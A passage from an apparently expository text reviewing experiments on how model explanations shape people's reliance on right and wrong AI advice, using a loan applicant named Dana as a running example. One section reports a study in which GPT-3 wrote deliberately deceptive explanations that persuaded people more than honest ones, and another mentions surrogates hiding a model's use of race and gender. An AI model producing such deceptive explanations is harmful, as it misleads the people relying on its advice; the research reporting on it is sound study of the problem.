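Readers often fill in what an explanation leaves unspecified, such as how far it applies. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, students who had seen a single LIME explanation of the income model made confident predictions for most new cases, although nothing told them which cases the weights fitted. Some of LIME's poor results may therefore come from this missing information rather than from the weights themselves.

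Readers also tend to take thresholds literally. In the wine and mushroom experiment, people who had learned a tree changed features more cautiously than people who had learned weights, probably because they aimed for values just past a threshold they remembered. This worked badly for wine, where the simulations did better with larger changes. That suggests the tree's thresholds differed from the points where the network's prediction changed. A bank that shows applicants a surrogate could at least state that its thresholds are approximate.

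Some people even believe they have received reasons when they have not. The spreadsheet users who saw only a suspicion score gave middling rather than very low ratings when asked whether they understood why the tool had marked a cell. Mukhtar and colleagues suspect that these users took the high score itself as the reason. If a bank told Dana only that her estimated risk was 42%, she might likewise feel informed without having learned anything about what produced the estimate.

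People's knowledge of a subject affects which explanations suit them. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. The students considered larger models more understandable for labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models more understandable for choosing contact lenses, which they were unlikely to know much about. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Allahyari and Lavesson thought extra steps could help people who can relate them to existing knowledge but burden people who can't. The doctors who found short rules unconvincing fit this pattern. A loan officer might therefore want a longer explanation than Dana does for the same refusal.

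The choice of participants also limits what the experiments show about applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues' students had studied machine learning, most of Forrest and colleagues' participants had university degrees, and the other studies often removed people who failed a quiz. Failure rates on those quizzes were high, so many members of the public would probably struggle with explanations that the remaining participants could use.

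### Which findings hold across studies

The most consistent result is that people like well-written text. They rated it above a table of weights, a bar chart and highlighted words in three unrelated tasks. The two studies that also measured understanding found no consistent gain over the plainer alternative, so a preference for text is poor evidence that it improves understanding. Preferences can be well founded. Most of the students who preferred anchors had good reason to, and the people who liked decision tables also made fewer mistakes with them. But it takes a separate test to show whether a given preference is misleading.

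The experiments also consistently show that people take longer to check more rules and readily draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. The results conflict on whether rules or weights are better, which seems to depend on the shape of the data, whether people are allowed to abstain, and whether they can still see the explanation. Dana can keep her letter in front of her, so it matters little if a rule is hard to remember. A clerk who answers questions from memory may do better with a few weights, as long as the bank's model doesn't depend heavily on thresholds.

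## How explanations change people's decisions

Suppose the bank's model only recommends and a loan officer decides. The officer may understand the reason given for refusing Dana and still not know whether refusing her is right. Tests of understanding don't measure this, because someone can predict a model's output perfectly without noticing when that output is wrong. Researchers therefore give people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without explanations, and record how often they follow the advice.

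### Accepting right and wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject. Sixteen measured accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Accuracy doesn't show whether people relied on the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

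Accuracy can improve even as overreliance gets worse. Suppose the officer decides on 100 applications and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 68 |
| With explanations | 68 of 80 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 77 |

Explanations raised accuracy by 9 points and overreliance by 15 points. The officer accepted more advice, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling the two apart. Accuracy rose because most of the advice was right.

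Let a be the share of advice that is right, R the share of right advice that people accept, and W the share of wrong advice that they accept. If there are only two possible answers, then

accuracy = aR + (1 − a)(1 − W).

If the acceptance rates for right advice (R) and wrong advice (W) both rise by d, accuracy changes by (2a − 1)d, where a is the share of advice that is right. When 80% of the advice is right, a 15-point rise in both rates raises accuracy by 9 points. The same rise has no effect on accuracy when half the advice is right, and it lowers accuracy by 3 points when 40% is right. The acceptance gap, R − W, is a better sign of whether people can tell right advice from wrong. It is 30 points in both rows of the table.

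These rates include cases where people would have reached the same answer without advice. According to Raees and Papangelis, many recent studies therefore record people's decisions before and after the advice. They report how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who were right at first resist wrong advice (relative self-reliance). If the officer is initially wrong in 30 cases where the model is right, and switches in 18 of them, relative AI reliance is 60%.

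### More accuracy and more overreliance

An experiment with used cars produced much the same pattern as the invented example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also read short explanations of the advice.

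People accepted 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy rose significantly with explanations. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice grew from 9.9 to 12.3 points, but there was no statistical evidence that explanations affected the two kinds of advice differently. The gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

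The experiment also varied how much of the model's output participants saw. Half saw only the overall advice, while the others also saw one prediction based on the photographs alone and another based on the specifications alone. The table shows all four combinations.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
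| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 5 points and acceptance of wrong advice rose by 8, while the gap hardly changed. Even the best group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

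The separate advice affected decisions only when the two conclusions agreed. In those cases, showing it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but both conclusions came from the same model, and the researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether the two agreed or not.

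In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of text in a different task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, which were right 80% of the time and in some conditions came with a written reason or highlighted passages. The first row of the table shows how often participants agreed with GPT-4's verdict in the condition where they did not see it.

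| What participants saw | Tutors: agreed with right / wrong verdicts | Others: agreed with right / wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 74.9% / 51.6% | 77.7% / 53.6% |
| Verdict | 79.4% / 66.0% | 86.6% / 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 79.8% / 65.4% | 90.1% / 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reason | 84.4% / 75.0% | 88.5% / 79.7% |

People made more than half of the same mistakes as GPT-4 even without seeing its verdicts, so the advice explains only part of the apparent overreliance. But the advice did make it harder for people to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between how often they agreed with right verdicts and with wrong ones was 23 or 24 points without the verdict, 11 to 13 with it, and about 9 with a written reason. People were still more accurate with the advice than without it, because most of the verdicts were right.

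Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept both right and wrong verdicts, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither improved accuracy significantly, and both slowed people down. A judgment took 6 or 7 seconds with the verdict alone and 10 to 12 with a written reason. The online participants followed the advice more than the tutors did and were more accurate, so in this task expertise mainly led people to reject good advice. Chen and colleagues made sure that GPT-4 was right on the first five items in every condition, which may have encouraged trust.

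### Rules for insulin doses

An if-then rule might work better than text because it states a threshold that people can compare with what they know. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating XAI*, in two experiments with 45 people each. Participants without diabetes imagined having type 1 diabetes and had to decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictional system advised them based on factors such as temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep.

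One group received contrastive rules, which explain why the system gave its advice instead of the alternative. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and add that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the alternative had been right. A third group saw no explanations. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so errors from an explanation method could not affect the results.

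The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones without advice. For each, they predicted the advice and picked the fact that would decide it. Those who had seen rules identified the decisive fact more often than the other two groups, but no group was significantly better at predicting the advice. Someone may remember that exercise matters but forget whether it calls for more or less insulin, or how many minutes make a difference.

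The group with rules also felt they understood the system better than the group without explanations did. But across all participants, this feeling was unrelated to how well they identified facts or predicted advice. Part of the problem may have been that the task was too easy, since people without explanations already picked the decisive fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Many participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. Several wanted to know why a rule held, which Clancey's medical students also could not learn from MYCIN.

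The second experiment tested participants' decisions, and the system now used partly wrong thresholds. For example, more than 17 minutes of exercise called for a lower dose, but the system adjusted for exercise only above 20 minutes. Its advice was right two thirds of the time. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 decisions while seeing the advice and any explanation.

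People given explanations based on rules or examples followed the advice more often than people given no explanation. The result for rules barely reached statistical significance, and did so only after the researchers excluded a participant who had followed a third of the advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. This is a likely inference, since they report only total acceptance and don't separate right from wrong advice. If accuracy stayed the same, acceptance of wrong advice must have risen by twice as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice. But if both rose equally, accuracy would have improved by only a third of the rise in acceptance, and groups of 15 people are too small to detect such a change.

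The rules displayed the system's faulty thresholds, so someone who knew that 17 minutes of exercise was enough could have caught the mistake by reading "20 minutes". But participants had to work out the true thresholds themselves, because the feedback during practice showed only whether a decision had been right. An experienced loan officer might know better than these participants where a threshold should lie, and the experiment doesn't show how such a person would use the rules.

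### Text that supports wrong answers

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people eight questions about short passages, with four right answers and four wrong ones from an AI system. With this even split, simply accepting more answers wouldn't change participants' accuracy, so any improvement had to come from better judgment. Participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%).

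Many wrong answers had some support in the text. For example, when asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, the system answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" and highlighted the part of the passage about him being posthumously declared the founder. The correct title, Khagan, was in the same sentence.

Some explanations came from people and others from machines, but the researchers told participants that an AI had produced them all. When an answer was wrong, its explanation still supported it. The researchers tested text explanations and highlighting on separate sets of questions, so each column below has its own baseline.

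| Text | Right judgments | Highlighted words | Right judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | None | 79% |
| Written by people | 77% | Chosen by people | 72% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 68% | Chosen by integrated gradients | 81% |
| Copied from the passage | 68% | Chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation | 73% |

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation compute how much each word influenced a neural network's answer. None of the differences within either set was significant. The experiment had about 15 people per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it provided no evidence that explanations generally helped people spot wrong answers.

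Participants rated highlighting by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlighting by integrated gradients, yet the group with integrated gradients made the most correct judgments. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the less helpful highlighting made participants read the passage more carefully. It did take them longer, but the difference in performance may be due to chance. Participants who trusted the system more also judged its answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly a result of the study's design, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong.

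Explanations can help people spot wrong advice if they tend to be worse when the advice is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied this with 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not radiologists. Each examined 80 chest X-rays with a system that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a sentence or two of text, 20 with a saliency map that marked the image regions most important to the suggestion, and 20 with both text and map. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the text.

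Text alone led to significant overreliance. Adding the saliency map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was, which is different from whether it was faithful to the model. This made it possible to compare four situations:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
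|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | Pneumonia: clinicians were very accurate, especially with text | Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs): they did worse than without an explanation |
| Suggestion wrong | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding in the lungs): the explanation misled them into agreeing | Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung): the explanation helped them notice the error |

If every explanation were more accurate, doctors would be less likely to reject good suggestions, but they would also lose a clue that a suggestion is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever its prediction is wrong, would help these doctors more than a system that always describes the X-ray correctly.

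A loan officer who reads Dana's free-text justification faces the same difficulty. Checking that she started her job recently and has existing debts would make the officer more confident in the refusal, but both facts are true whether or not she would have repaid the loan.

### Evidence that people can open

The bank could also attach the documents behind a recommendation, so that officers can check the citations and judge for themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen.

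One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence and the claim agreed or conflicted. A third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Acceptance gap (points) | Opened all evidence |
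|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |

The use of verdicts did not differ significantly. Participants said they relied on the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else, and only three never opened a document. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links.

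Warren and colleagues infer that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. The results fit this view but can't establish it, because every participant had access to the evidence. Rejecting a verdict was also easier than in the other experiments, because it meant asking for more research. Participants in the used-car study had to commit to the opposite answer.

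People who received an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the explanation seemed to summarise the documents well enough. This saves time if the summary is accurate, but people who skip the documents won't find out if it's wrong. Even those who read the documents may misjudge them. The researchers had hidden the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

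### Explanations written to deceive

Most of the wrong explanations in these experiments were unintentional. A company can also mislead people on purpose, as shown by the rule surrogates that hid a model's use of race and gender, and language models make it easy to do the same in fluent text. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how persuasive such text is in an experiment with 1,192 people in the United States.

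GPT-3 wrote one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements. Participants rated how true a statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw the AI's feedback and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read an explanation. About half the feedback was deceptive, and participants did not learn this until the end.

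Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than the same wrong verdicts did without explanations. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. The researchers generated several versions of each explanation and kept the best, so the results show what a careful deceiver could achieve with a model that is now very old. The labels were imperfect, as one of the paper's examples of a deceptive explanation correctly states that an aeroplane's black box is bright orange.

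Neither strong reasoning skill nor low trust in AI necessarily protected participants. A cognitive reflection test measured reasoning skill by asking questions whose obvious answer is wrong, which shows whether people stop to think.

The logic of the explanation made more difference. People found explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow from the premises even if the premises were true. One headline in the experiment reported that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand to take advantage of support for Donald Trump. The AI called the headline true and explained that Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Even if both premises are true, the expansion doesn't follow from them.

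Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would help against careless deception, but a valid argument can still start from a false premise. "The bank refuses everyone with two late payments, and you have two" is valid, but the bank has no such rule. Dana could not detect this by logic alone and would have to check the premise.

### Which remedies help people tell right from wrong

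In the example at the start, explanations raised the officer's acceptance of right advice from 70% to 85% and of wrong advice from 40% to 55%. A warning that returned both figures to their original levels would cut overreliance by 15 points, but it would also reduce the number of right decisions from 77 to 68. A remedy that returned only the acceptance of wrong advice to 40% would cut overreliance by the same amount and raise the number of right decisions to 80. A study that reports only a fall in overreliance therefore can't show whether decisions got better or worse.

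One proposal is to give people reasons for both answers so that they have to weigh them. The contrastive rules for insulin doses were a weak version of this, because they showed when the system would have given different advice without giving reasons for that advice. Warren and colleagues describe a stronger version called evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each answer and recommends neither.

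The used-car experiment came close to testing the idea. When the conclusions from the photographs and the specifications disagreed, participants in one group could read an argument for each answer. Showing the separate conclusions in these cases barely changed how often people accepted right advice (68.8% to 69.4%) or rejected wrong advice (46.2% to 46.7%), averaged over those with and without explanations. But the system still recommended an answer, and neither argument included a response to the other. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict itself, but nobody in their experiment saw such an explanation.

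A second opinion that disagrees with an AI may only make people more sceptical in general. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues in which such disagreement made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. The evidence is mixed, though, as Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures with a positive influence on reliance.

Stating uncertainty clearly affected acceptance in the fact-checking experiment. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low scores. This could not help them, because the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty was unrelated to correctness. The same reaction would be useful if a bank's model were right more often when it was certain. Suppose the model is certain about 60 of 100 applications and right on 55 of them, and uncertain about the other 40 and right on 25. An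 officer who accepts 63% of the certain recommendations and 47% of the uncertain ones will accept 58% of the correct recommendations and 51% of the wrong ones, a 7-point gap due to the score alone.

Explaining the uncertainty in words added no detectable benefit. Participants used both right and wrong verdicts less with these explanations than with explanations of the verdict. The gap between their use of right and wrong verdicts grew slightly, but the increase was well within chance. Some participants found the explanations contradictory, which may be unavoidable when a text lists reasons for and against its own conclusion. Raees and Papangelis classify showing uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, but Mishra and colleagues cite studies in which people distinguished right from wrong advice better after learning how likely the advice was to be correct. The effect probably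 depends largely on how well the stated uncertainty predicts errors.

A third proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think about a case before they can accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing as a positive influence, and Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Neither summary includes separate figures for right and wrong advice, so the improvement could come partly from people accepting less advice overall.

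Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is also hard to test as a remedy. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so, because measures such as relative AI reliance need an initial answer. An experiment can't measure the effect of deciding first if every condition requires it. Deciding first is not a complete defence, since Danry and colleagues' participants rated every statement before they saw the AI's feedback, and deceptive explanations still changed their minds.

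The X-ray study provides the best evidence of better judgment. Adding a saliency map to the text explanation reduced overreliance and improved decisions. The system was right 70% of the time, so the doctors would have made worse decisions if they had simply accepted less of its advice, right and wrong alike. They must have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Kayser and colleagues don't establish why, but the map may have directed the doctors to a part of the image that they could examine for themselves. A loan officer has less to examine, because documents can confirm Dana's debts and credit score but not whether she will repay.
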